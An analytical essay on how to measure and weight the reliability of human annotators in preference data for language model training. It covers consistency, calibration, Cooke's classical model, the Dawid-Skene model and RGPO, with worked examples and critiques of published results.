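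The suggested minimum of 15–20 repeats for a reliable individual estimate is optimistic. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave around people, uses 20 repeated scenarios per participant and gives more consistent participants more weight. But if a participant's answers match on 16 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency is 58% to 92%, the same as the interval for accuracy when 16 of 20 gold items are correct. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who guesses between two options, since a guesser would match on 16 or more only 0.6% of the time, but too few to distinguish a fairly consistent annotator from a very consistent one.

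### What Ghafouri and colleagues found

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, using scores out of 100 rather than choices between two responses. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges that all its annotators were based in the United States, that it covers only English, and that rating prompts does not fully capture the harm in real conversations.

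The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They compared numerical representations of the prompts on a scale where 1 means identical, and required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within one person's ratings. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

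Both figures probably overstate the problem. For PRISM, the main results list 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while an appendix lists 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same thresholds. The two counts evidently come from different pools of pairs, and only the 55% rate is close to the 56.4% median. More importantly, the search matched only prompts, and two different answers to the same prompt may deserve different scores. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had practically identical responses.

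The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It is based on 673 observations of just seven prompt pairs, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. In 106 observations of those four pairs, annotators rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The paper's later analysis classes these observations as consistent, but the headline figure includes them among its 240 inconsistent ones because of the size of the gap. Counting them as consistent would lower the overall inconsistency rate from 36% to 20%.

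Stricter tests still found striking reversals. In 44 PRISM cases, the same person had scored exactly the same prompt and response from the same model at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave people no basis for a preference and they answered because the task required it.
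- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- Four looked like misread or misunderstood tasks, such as a score of 91 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- One looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

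Ghafouri and colleagues note that these categories are interpretations. The 44 cases cannot show how common such reversals are, because the selection excluded everyone who gave steady scores.

In PluriHarms, three of the seven prompt pairs made the same request in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations of these pairs. The rate was 5% for a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Its average score also dropped by 15 points between wordings, so annotators may have read the two versions as different requests. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In a follow-up survey, two of 15 participants changed a score by 15 points or more when only the wording changed.

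To see whether inconsistency biases the data, the researchers scored each annotator's consistency. They sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio counted as consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Giving consistent annotators more weight would therefore make a model trained on such data more cautious as well as less noisy.

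Part of that link may come from how consistency is measured. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a person who rates them all near 100 looks more consistent than a person who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones.

Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes this experiment differently. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and compared the majority verdict of the full pool with that of each half. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the consistent half and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. If there were about 150 prompts, the 18.6% would match the two counts combined. If that is how it was calculated, removing the inconsistent half alone changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts. The filter removed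 half the annotators rather than a few extreme cases.

Developers could not have identified the inconsistent annotators in advance. The researchers tried to predict the ratio for 97 annotators from sex, race, age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological measures and other traits, and none had a clear effect. In the same model, differences between harm themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation and differences between annotators for only about a tenth, so a single consistency weight per annotator would miss most of that variation.

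Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. They did not train one.

### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, annotators are well calibrated if they are right on about 70% of the labels they call 70% certain and about 90% of those they call 90% certain. Labelling firms often use "calibrating" to mean training annotators until their labels agree with reference answers, which is a matter of accuracy.

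To measure calibration, a developer asks annotators to label gold items and state the probability that each label is right. The Brier score is the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated probability and o is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an annotator who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Take two annotators who each get 80 of 100 gold items right. One always states 80% confidence, the other 99%:

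- 0.8 × (0.80 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0)² = 0.160
- 0.8 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.99 − 0)² = 0.196

The difference of 0.036 is the square of the second annotator's overconfidence, 0.99 − 0.80.

The first annotator is perfectly calibrated, but because they state 80% for every item, the developer can't tell which labels are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a third annotator also gets 80 right, but states 95% on 60 items (57 of them correct) and 57.5% on the other 40 (23 correct). Their Brier score is 0.126. This annotator is the most useful of the three for weighting individual labels, because the developer can give less weight to the 40 they were less sure about.

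Gross overconfidence shows up even in a short test. If an annotator claims 99% confidence but gets 16 of 20 items right, the 95% interval for their accuracy ends at 92%, well below their claim. Verbal confidence scales like MultiPref's are harder to score, because a developer would first have to find out how often labels at each level of confidence are right.

### Cooke's classical model

Outside machine learning, researchers have studied for decades whether it helps to weight people by how well they know their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, in the late 1980s, and engineers and scientists have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and disease. Experts first answer seed questions from their own field, which, like gold items, have answers that the analyst knows and the experts don't.

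For each seed question, experts usually state three numbers. They consider the true value 5% likely to fall below the lowest, equally likely to fall on either side of the middle one, and 5% likely to exceed the highest. The three numbers create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the mismatch over N seed questions:

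T = 2N · Σ sₖ log(sₖ / pₖ)

Here sₖ is the share of true values that fell in range k, and pₖ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. The calibration score is the probability, taken from a chi-squared table, that such an expert would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

With 20 seed questions, an expert whose four ranges contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true values has a T of 1.8 and a calibration score of 0.62. An overconfident expert with 5 true values in each range has a T of 20.4 and a calibration score of 0.00014. An expert's weight is the calibration score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. Information scores differ far less than calibration scores, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

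*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) pooled 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts failed calibration tests at the usual 5% significance level. An expert title is therefore poor evidence of good calibration.

The early evidence for weighting was weak. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and a colleague had judged the weighted forecasts by the method's own scoring formula and on the same seed questions that set the weights. Later evaluations tested the weights on seed questions that had not been used to set them. In the first, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, and weighting beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies,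 but later found none across 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that leaving out one question biases the test against weighting, because whoever did badly on that question gains weight before being tested on it. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49.

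Those wins are still measured with the method's own score, and they come from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was lower with weights (0.43) than without (0.54). Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights gave central estimates 46% closer to the truth than averaging their best guesses did, and adding weights raised this to 65%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from asking experts about their uncertainty.

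A different test shows that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected if the differences between experts were luck.

Identifying the skilled experts is harder. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them went from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

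Related seed questions make this worse. Calleo shows that if several questions depend on the same surprise, such as one unusual year, every expert gets them wrong together and looks badly calibrated. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18–21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11–13 independent ones. A gold set with many items on one topic probably has the same weakness.

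It is unknown whether any of this carries over to preference labels, because Cooke's experts estimated quantities and did not choose between responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), the nearest test, used a panel of language models as the experts and had them answer exam questions. Cooke's weights gave 85.85% accuracy with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty, while weighting by accuracy alone stayed near 85.1%. With five seed questions, however, a simpler global weighting did better than Cooke's, at 86.52%.

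### When the measures disagree

Four hypothetical annotators show how much the measures can differ. The consistency figures for the two good judges are based on the assumption that their mistakes are random.

| Annotator | Labels right | Same answer on repeats | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge who admits doubt | 80% | 68% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Good judge who is overconfident | 80% | 68% | 99% | 0.20 |
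| Always picks the longer response | 60% | 100% | 95% | 0.36 |
| Guesses and says so | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Accuracy is the best single basis for a weight. Weighting by consistency would give the most influence to the person who only looks at length, and weighting by Brier score would rank the guesser above that person, although the guesser's labels are worthless and the other person's are right 60% of the time. The other measures are more useful for diagnosis. Low consistency limits how accurate an annotator can be, and developers can measure it without experts. Calibration shows whether they can trust an annotator's "not sure".

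An annotator can also be highly consistent and still misunderstand the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass every repeat test while judging different qualities. Interviews with annotators can uncover this.

### Annotators who game the tests

If pay or influence depends on a test, annotators have a reason to look for easier ways to pass it than judging well. The simplest is to remember the gold items. An annotator who is right 65% of the time but recognises half the gold items scores 82.5%. The busiest annotators have the most opportunity to do this. If 5% of the work comes from a bank of 200 gold items, someone who labels 6,400 comparisons sees 320 gold items, so some must repeat, while someone who labels 184 sees about nine. Developers can retire gold items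 after a few uses and check whether annotators do better on old ones than on new ones.

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes paying annotators partly by how often they agree with themselves on duplicated items. In its model, an annotator makes a real effort on a share η of the items and guesses on the rest. Even with effort, there is a probability δ that the second label is a guess. The expected agreement is then

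1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, an agreement rate of 80% implies that the annotator made a real effort on two-thirds of the items. The weak point is the assumption that lazy annotators guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer response agrees with themselves every time and would collect the full bonus. This kind of contract therefore also needs gold items.

Paying annotators for agreeing with each other encourages them to give the label they expect from the majority. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that belongs to a family of schemes called peer prediction. It pays two annotators according to how often they agree on shared items, minus how often their answers match on unrelated items. Two honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 18 points. Two who always answer "left" agree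 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. However, two who always pick the longer response agree on every shared item but, if positions are random, on only half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 50 points, far more than the honest pair.

Annotators may also misstate their confidence. Suppose the developer pays c for a correct label and 1 − c for a wrong one, where c is the annotator's stated probability of being correct. An annotator who is 80% sure expects to earn 0.68 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming certainty, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same annotator expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty, and reporting one's true confidence always minimizes the expected penalty. Paying a bonus to only the top few scorers can bring back the incentive to exaggerate, because claiming certainty raises the best score an annotator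 can get by luck.

None of these schemes stops an accurate annotator who wants to steer the model. They can answer the gold items honestly, earn a high weight, and then use that weight to influence the model through contested comparisons that have no gold label.

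## Estimating reliability when there is no answer key

Gold items require expert answers, but a developer can estimate reliability without them if several annotators label the same comparisons, because accurate annotators agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

The earlier formula linking agreement to accuracy assumed two equally reliable annotators. If their accuracies p₁ and p₂ differ but their mistakes are still independent, their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

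2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

One agreement rate is not enough to find two accuracies. Three annotators supply three agreement rates for three unknowns, and the solution for the first annotator is

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and annotator 1's accuracy, p₁, is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for annotator 2 and 60% for annotator 3.

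Anthropologists use this principle in cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in 1986. The method estimates how well each member of a community knows its shared beliefs, such as which illnesses are contagious, from how often members give the same answers. It also tests whether the community has a single set of answers. The data pass if one underlying pattern explains much more of the agreement than the next one does, usually at least three times as much. Preference data that failed this test might come from two groups with different standards.

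### The Dawid-Skene model

In practice, annotators label different comparisons and make different kinds of mistakes. Most methods for such data descend from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which deals with errors in patient records and shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response.

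The model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each label for each possible true answer. This one belongs to a hypothetical annotator who leans towards the response on the left:

| | Labels left better | Labels right better |
|---|---|---|
| Left is truly better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right is truly better | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A "right" label from this annotator is strong evidence because it is six times as likely when the right-hand response is better as when the left-hand one is. A "left" label is weaker evidence because it is only 2.25 times as likely when the left-hand response is better. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

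If the developer knew the true answers, filling in the matrices would only take counting. If the developer knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true answer. The EM procedure alternates between these two calculations:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true answers.
2. Estimate each annotator's matrix by counting. The entry for true answer t and label k is Σ γᵢₜ·[label is k] / Σ γᵢₜ, summed over the comparisons i that the annotator labelled. Here γᵢₜ is the current probability that t is the true answer to comparison i, and the bracket is 1 if the annotator gave label k and 0 otherwise.
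3. Recalculate the probabilities. γᵢₜ is proportional to πₜ times the matrix entries for all the labels on comparison i, where πₜ is the overall share of comparisons whose true answer is t. The developer updates πₜ in each round as the average of γᵢₜ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable under the model as they were in the round before, but the procedure can still stop at a local optimum. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that this makes the result's quality hard to guarantee in general, so the starting point matters.

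### Two rounds by hand

In this simplified example, each annotator has a single accuracy, and the two responses in each comparison are equally likely to be better. Ana, Ben and Cara each label the same ten comparisons. All three agree on four. Ana disagrees with the other two once, Ben twice and Cara three times.

Ana agrees with the majority vote on 9 of 10 comparisons, Ben on 8 and Cara on 7. If the majority is taken as correct, their odds of being right are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. Because the model treats mistakes as independent, the odds that an answer is right are the product of the odds of the annotators who chose it, divided by the odds of those who didn't. On the comparison where Ana disagrees with Ben and Cara, the odds in favour of the majority are 4 × 2.33 / 9 = 1.04, or a 51% chance of being right.

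The second round repeats the count with these probabilities in place of certainties. Ana's new accuracy is

(4 × 0.988 + 1 × 0.491 + 2 × 0.840 + 3 × 0.939) / 10 = 0.89

Ben's accuracy falls to 0.76 and Cara's to 0.63. Recalculating the odds gives the last column.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Comparisons | Chance that the majority is right, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
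| Ana | 1 | 50.9% | 39.2% |
| Ben | 2 | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| Cara | 3 | 93.9% | 94.0% |

After two rounds, the method ranks Ana's answer above the one Ben and Cara gave, because she agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other.

If the rounds continue, Ana's estimated accuracy reaches exactly 100% after dozens of rounds, while Ben's settles at 70% and Cara's at 60%, but ten comparisons are too few to show that anyone is perfect. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) warn in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Related methods are also prone to extremes. In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017) worked through a different weighting scheme using three workers who judged whether product listings matched. After six questions, the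 scheme gave the workers weights of 16.09, 0.29 and practically zero. It still got all six answers right, while majority vote got one wrong and tied on another.

The usual remedy is to add imaginary labels before counting. Pullin and colleagues' software adds the equivalent of eight labels for each true answer, 60% of them correct. An annotator who labelled ten items with the same true answer and got nine right then gets an estimate of 77% for that answer. A hierarchical version of the model learns the typical confusion matrix from the whole group and pulls each annotator's estimates towards it, most strongly for those with few labels.

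Having some known answers also helps. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two language models that classified code comments. Estimating accuracy from agreement alone requires at least three annotators. With only two, the researchers started the procedure from 400 human labels.

### When agreement misleads

The method needs annotators to label the same comparisons, and in preference data any two annotators share few. In MultiPref, 227 annotators labeled an average of 184 comparisons each, and each comparison received four labels. If the comparisons had been assigned at random, two annotators would typically have shared only two or three. EM reduces this problem by comparing each annotator with the inferred answers, which pool everyone's labels, but its estimate is still poor for an annotator with few labels.

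Shared mistakes distort these estimates more. Suppose one careful annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others always pick the longer response, which is right 60% of the time. The two length-pickers always agree with each other, and they agree with the careful annotator on 58% of comparisons. From these agreement rates, the formula for three annotators estimates the length-pickers' accuracy at 100% and the careful annotator's at 58%. More labels of the same kind would make the developer more confident in these wrong estimates.

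Difficulty produces a milder version of the problem, because mistakes cluster on comparisons that are hard for everyone, even when annotators work separately. Zheng and colleagues classify the Dawid-Skene model as having no term for difficulty. A later method, GLAD, adds one. It models the probability that an annotator of skill q correctly answers a task of easiness d as 1 / (1 + e^(−dq)). An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when d is 1 and 62% when d is 0.25.

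The model also assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout, whatever the subject, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out.

Finally, most annotators have to be right more often than wrong. Agreement rates stay the same if every accuracy p becomes 1 − p, so they can't be used to tell whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong. Starting EM from the majority vote favours the solution in which the majority is right. If two annotators share a misconception and are right only 30% of the time, while a third is right 90% of the time, EM estimates their accuracies as 70%, 70% and 10%. Annotators in a minority who consistently prefer different behaviour from an assistant also get low scores, even if they make no mistakes.

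### When only a few people know the answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer without an answer key. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose response B repeats a common misconception and response A corrects it. If 65% of annotators prefer B, they might expect only 20% of people to choose A. The other 35% choose A because they know the facts, but they realise that most people don't, so they expect only 30% to choose A. The average prediction for A is therefore 23.5%. A wins because its actual share, 35%, is higher than that, even though most annotators prefer B.

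This works because informed people can often predict the common mistake, while people who make it rarely anticipate the correction. The method needs an extra question per label and a fairly large group, since with four annotators one person's choice moves the actual share by 25 percentage points. It is therefore better suited to checking a few gold items than to labelling a whole dataset. It also assumes that one answer is correct, so it may not help much with matters of taste.

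### Reliability from rankings

The Dawid-Skene model treats each comparison as a separate question. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, uses the connections between comparisons. It gives every item a Bradley-Terry score and every annotator a reliability, and combines them in the formula used earlier to value a label. It estimates scores and reliabilities together, so annotators need not have judged the same pair. If others rank text A above B and B above C, choosing C over A counts against an annotator. It counts less if A and C have similar scores, since even a good annotator could choose either. Chen and colleagues' data on how hard texts are to read became a standard test. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (2021), which documents a software library for combining labels, uses the data to test pairwise methods.

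In most RLHF datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, so no response links one comparison to another. Response scores then have to come from a model that can generalise across responses, as in methods that run EM during training.

### Does it beat majority vote?

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods for inferring correct answers from crowdsourced labels, including majority vote, on five public datasets. No method was consistently the best across datasets.

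Reviews of the field disagree on whether more elaborate methods improve on majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses majority vote partly because earlier studies had found it better than Dawid-Skene and GLAD for groups of 10–20 fairly good annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) concludes that more elaborate methods can produce better reference labels. Both cite a 2018 comparison by Silviu Paun and colleagues in support. Pullin and colleagues cite the same comparison as evidence that the hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene generally predicts better than the original.

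In practice, majority voting has been more common than Dawid-Skene. The 2023 review found it in 34% of the dataset papers it examined, and found Dawid-Skene in only two. One team had tried a probabilistic method and reported better results from majority voting. For 46% of the labelled datasets, the papers did not clearly report how disagreements were resolved.

The mixed results make sense, because weighting can't improve on a majority vote when annotators are similarly accurate. If three people are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, the best annotator's odds of being right are 2.33, and the combined odds of the other two are 1.5 × 1.86 = 2.79. A weighted vote therefore always matches the majority, even if their reliabilities are known exactly. With accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, as in the earlier example, it always follows the best annotator. Estimating reliability helps only when annotators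 differ enough in skill, and those differences are measured well enough, for the gain from weighting to exceed the loss from estimation errors.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene model to language model training in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which they presented at ICML in 2026. RGPO infers a preference for each comparison and a reliability score for each annotator, then uses the scores to set the agreement-based weights described earlier.

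The estimation allows three answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie), so each confusion matrix has nine entries. Huang and colleagues run EM on the helpfulness labels and take the most probable true answer for each comparison. They drop comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie, because DPO needs a winner and a loser.

An annotator's reliability score is the average of three probabilities of giving the correct label, one each for when the true answer is the first response, the second response or a tie, so ties count as much as either preference. Someone who always recognises the better response but never calls a tie scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, close to the MultiPref average of 0.646. A middling score may therefore reflect reluctance to call ties more than poor judgement. Annotators who happened to label many ambiguous comparisons probably score lower too, because the model has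 no term for difficulty and gives only partial credit when the true answer is uncertain. Huang and colleagues, however, state that the scores do not penalise these annotators.

To calculate a comparison's weight, RGPO sets aside the tie votes and divides each remaining annotator's reliability by the total. Adding up the shares on each side gives P for response A and 1 − P for response B. The consistency s is 1 minus the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

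s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

The final weight is

½·(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, and λ controls how much the weights vary. The main experiments use λ = 1. For four annotators with equal reliability, the weights are:

| Vote | Consistency s | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3–1 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
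| 2–2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weights vary only mildly, with a unanimous comparison counting less than twice as much as an evenly split one. Annotators' reliability hardly affects them. If two annotators with scores of 0.8 oppose two with scores of 0.5, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Tie votes are excluded, so two votes for A and two ties get the same weight as four votes for A, unless EM labels the comparison a tie.

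Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two datasets. They added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO removes the reference model and adjusts for response length, and IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error. Each baseline used ordinary majority votes and also dropped ties.

RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 35.55% to 38.30% for Llama trained on MultiPref with DPO. This win rate rose in all 12 combinations of method, model and dataset, by a median of 2.4 points, and the Arena-Hard score rose in 10. This consistency is the best evidence for the method, since a single gain of two or three points could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues mark some gains as statistically significant, but they list only one training seed, so the tests may not capture how much results vary between training runs.

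The three largest gains came with SimPO, which was unstable on these data. On the second dataset, SimPO cut Llama's ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.61% before preference training to 12.31%. Adding RGPO raised the win rate to 25.60%, still lower than before preference training.

### Where RGPO's gain came from

Huang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using DPO with Llama on MultiPref. The table gives percentages:

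| Version | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Low-confidence labels removed | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| Consistency weights without estimation | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Estimation without weights | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Estimation with unscaled weights s | 39.06 | 35.54 | – |
| Full RGPO, λ = 1 | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
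| Full RGPO, λ = 3 | 41.85 | 39.08 | 45.20 |

Inferring the labels accounts for 1.93 of the 2.75 points gained in the length-controlled rate. The weights add the other 0.82, but only in the tanh form. Using s directly eliminates the whole gain, perhaps because it removes evenly split comparisons and gives a 3–1 vote a fifth of full weight. Of the four other ways of scaling the weights tested, including no scaling, only one scored above the version without weights, by 0.06 points.

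The results for different values of λ suggest that much of this is noise. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 barely changed the weights, whose range narrowed from 0.50–0.69 to 0.50–0.66. But the length-controlled rate rose from 36.40% to 39.08%, almost as much as the headline gain. The weights that varied least produced the best length-controlled score in the set. Huang and colleagues attribute this score to "aggressive scaling", although a larger λ makes the weights more equal in their formula.

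The inferred labels differ from majority votes largely in how many ties they contain. Majority vote labeled 12.27% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, while RGPO labeled 29.03% as ties. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. Training time per epoch also fell by 19%, so the efficiency gain Huang and colleagues report is what one would expect from the smaller dataset alone.

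Dropping doubtful comparisons may account for much of the improvement. One could test this by removing the same number of comparisons with a simpler rule, such as dropping those with the closest votes, and training on the rest. Huang and colleagues did not run this test. In their closest experiment, they removed labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, but these were only 4% of the labels.

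The lowest reliability scores matter most, but they are also the least trustworthy. Most MultiPref annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues traced the scores below 0.4 mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. For someone with a true score of 0.65 and six labels spread evenly over the three answers, the standard error is about 19 percentage points, even if the true answers are known. With 184 labels, it is under 4. With only six labels, the developer knows little about the annotator, and the hierarchical model would have moved a low score towards the average.

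The second dataset gives a more basic reason for doubt, because it does not record who gave each rating. It contains the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, for 11,824 pairs of responses. Huang and colleagues used a rating's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity, so "annotator 1" is whoever's rating was listed first for each comparison. They estimated reliabilities of 0.479 to 0.699 for the six positions.

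The RGPO paper argues that the rating positions in HelpSteer2 carry useful information because their ratings differ systematically. The first three positions have higher average scores that vary less. These differences could come from the order in which someone arranged the ratings, so they don't show that each position corresponds to one person. Even so, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate for DPO with Llama by 3.04 points on HelpSteer2, compared with 2.75 on MultiPref, where the annotators are identified. RGPO again called many more comparisons ties than majority vote did, 31.90% compared with 11.71%. If the method works just as well without knowing who the annotators are, identifying the good ones is probably not the main source of its gains.

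HelpSteer2 was also a poor training set for Qwen. The untrained model had a length-controlled rate of 49.12%, higher than that of any of the six versions trained on HelpSteer2, with or without RGPO.

### Ordinary users as annotators

Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes show users two responses and ask which they prefer. Each user judges responses to their own prompts, so no two users label the same comparison and the Dawid-Skene model does not apply. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, one known to be stronger. Users who read carefully should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random.

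They give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If the stronger model's response is better on a share μ of prompts, the user chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time (μ = 0.8), a user with attentiveness η = 0.2 picks it 56% of the time. An expectation-maximization (EM) procedure estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's probable attentiveness. The developer trains only on labels from users estimated to be attentive.

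Choices alone are not enough to estimate both η and μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and an inattentive user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. If μ is the same for everyone, an error in μ changes the attentiveness estimates but should mostly preserve the ranking of users. If μ varies between users, someone who asks about a subject on which the two models are equally good will look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic or estimating μ for each user with a reward model.

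They tested the method on 400 simulated users with up to 50 labels each, and trained two models with DPO. Keeping the 80% of users who looked most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its untrained version in all eight experiments, by 1 to 8 points. In a test of different model pairs, the gap between the models proved essential:

| Share of prompts on which the stronger model is better (μ) | Win rate with all users | With estimated attentive users | With truly attentive users |
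|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Cai and Li tested the method only on simulated users, under conditions that favoured it. In half of the eight experiments, exactly 80% of users were attentive, so the cutoff matched the true share, which a developer would not know. The simulated inattentive users guessed at random. A real user who always picks the longer response would look attentive if the stronger model writes longer responses, and a user with good reason to prefer the weaker model's style would look inattentive. A reward model from Skywork both supplied the attentive users' choices and judged the trained models, so the higher win rates show that filtering brought the models closer to that reward model's preferences.

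## Turning reliability into weights

The formula for turning an annotator's accuracy into a weight depends on how the developer uses the label. When annotators vote on a comparison with a definite answer, a very accurate annotator should be able to overrule several weaker ones. The best annotators should have a smaller advantage in a training loss, where many comparisons are close.

### Weights for a vote

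Suppose several annotators label the same comparison, their mistakes are independent, and either response is equally likely to be better. As in the EM example, an annotator with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of the response they choose by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the more probable answer is the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where each annotator's weight is

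log(p / (1 − p))

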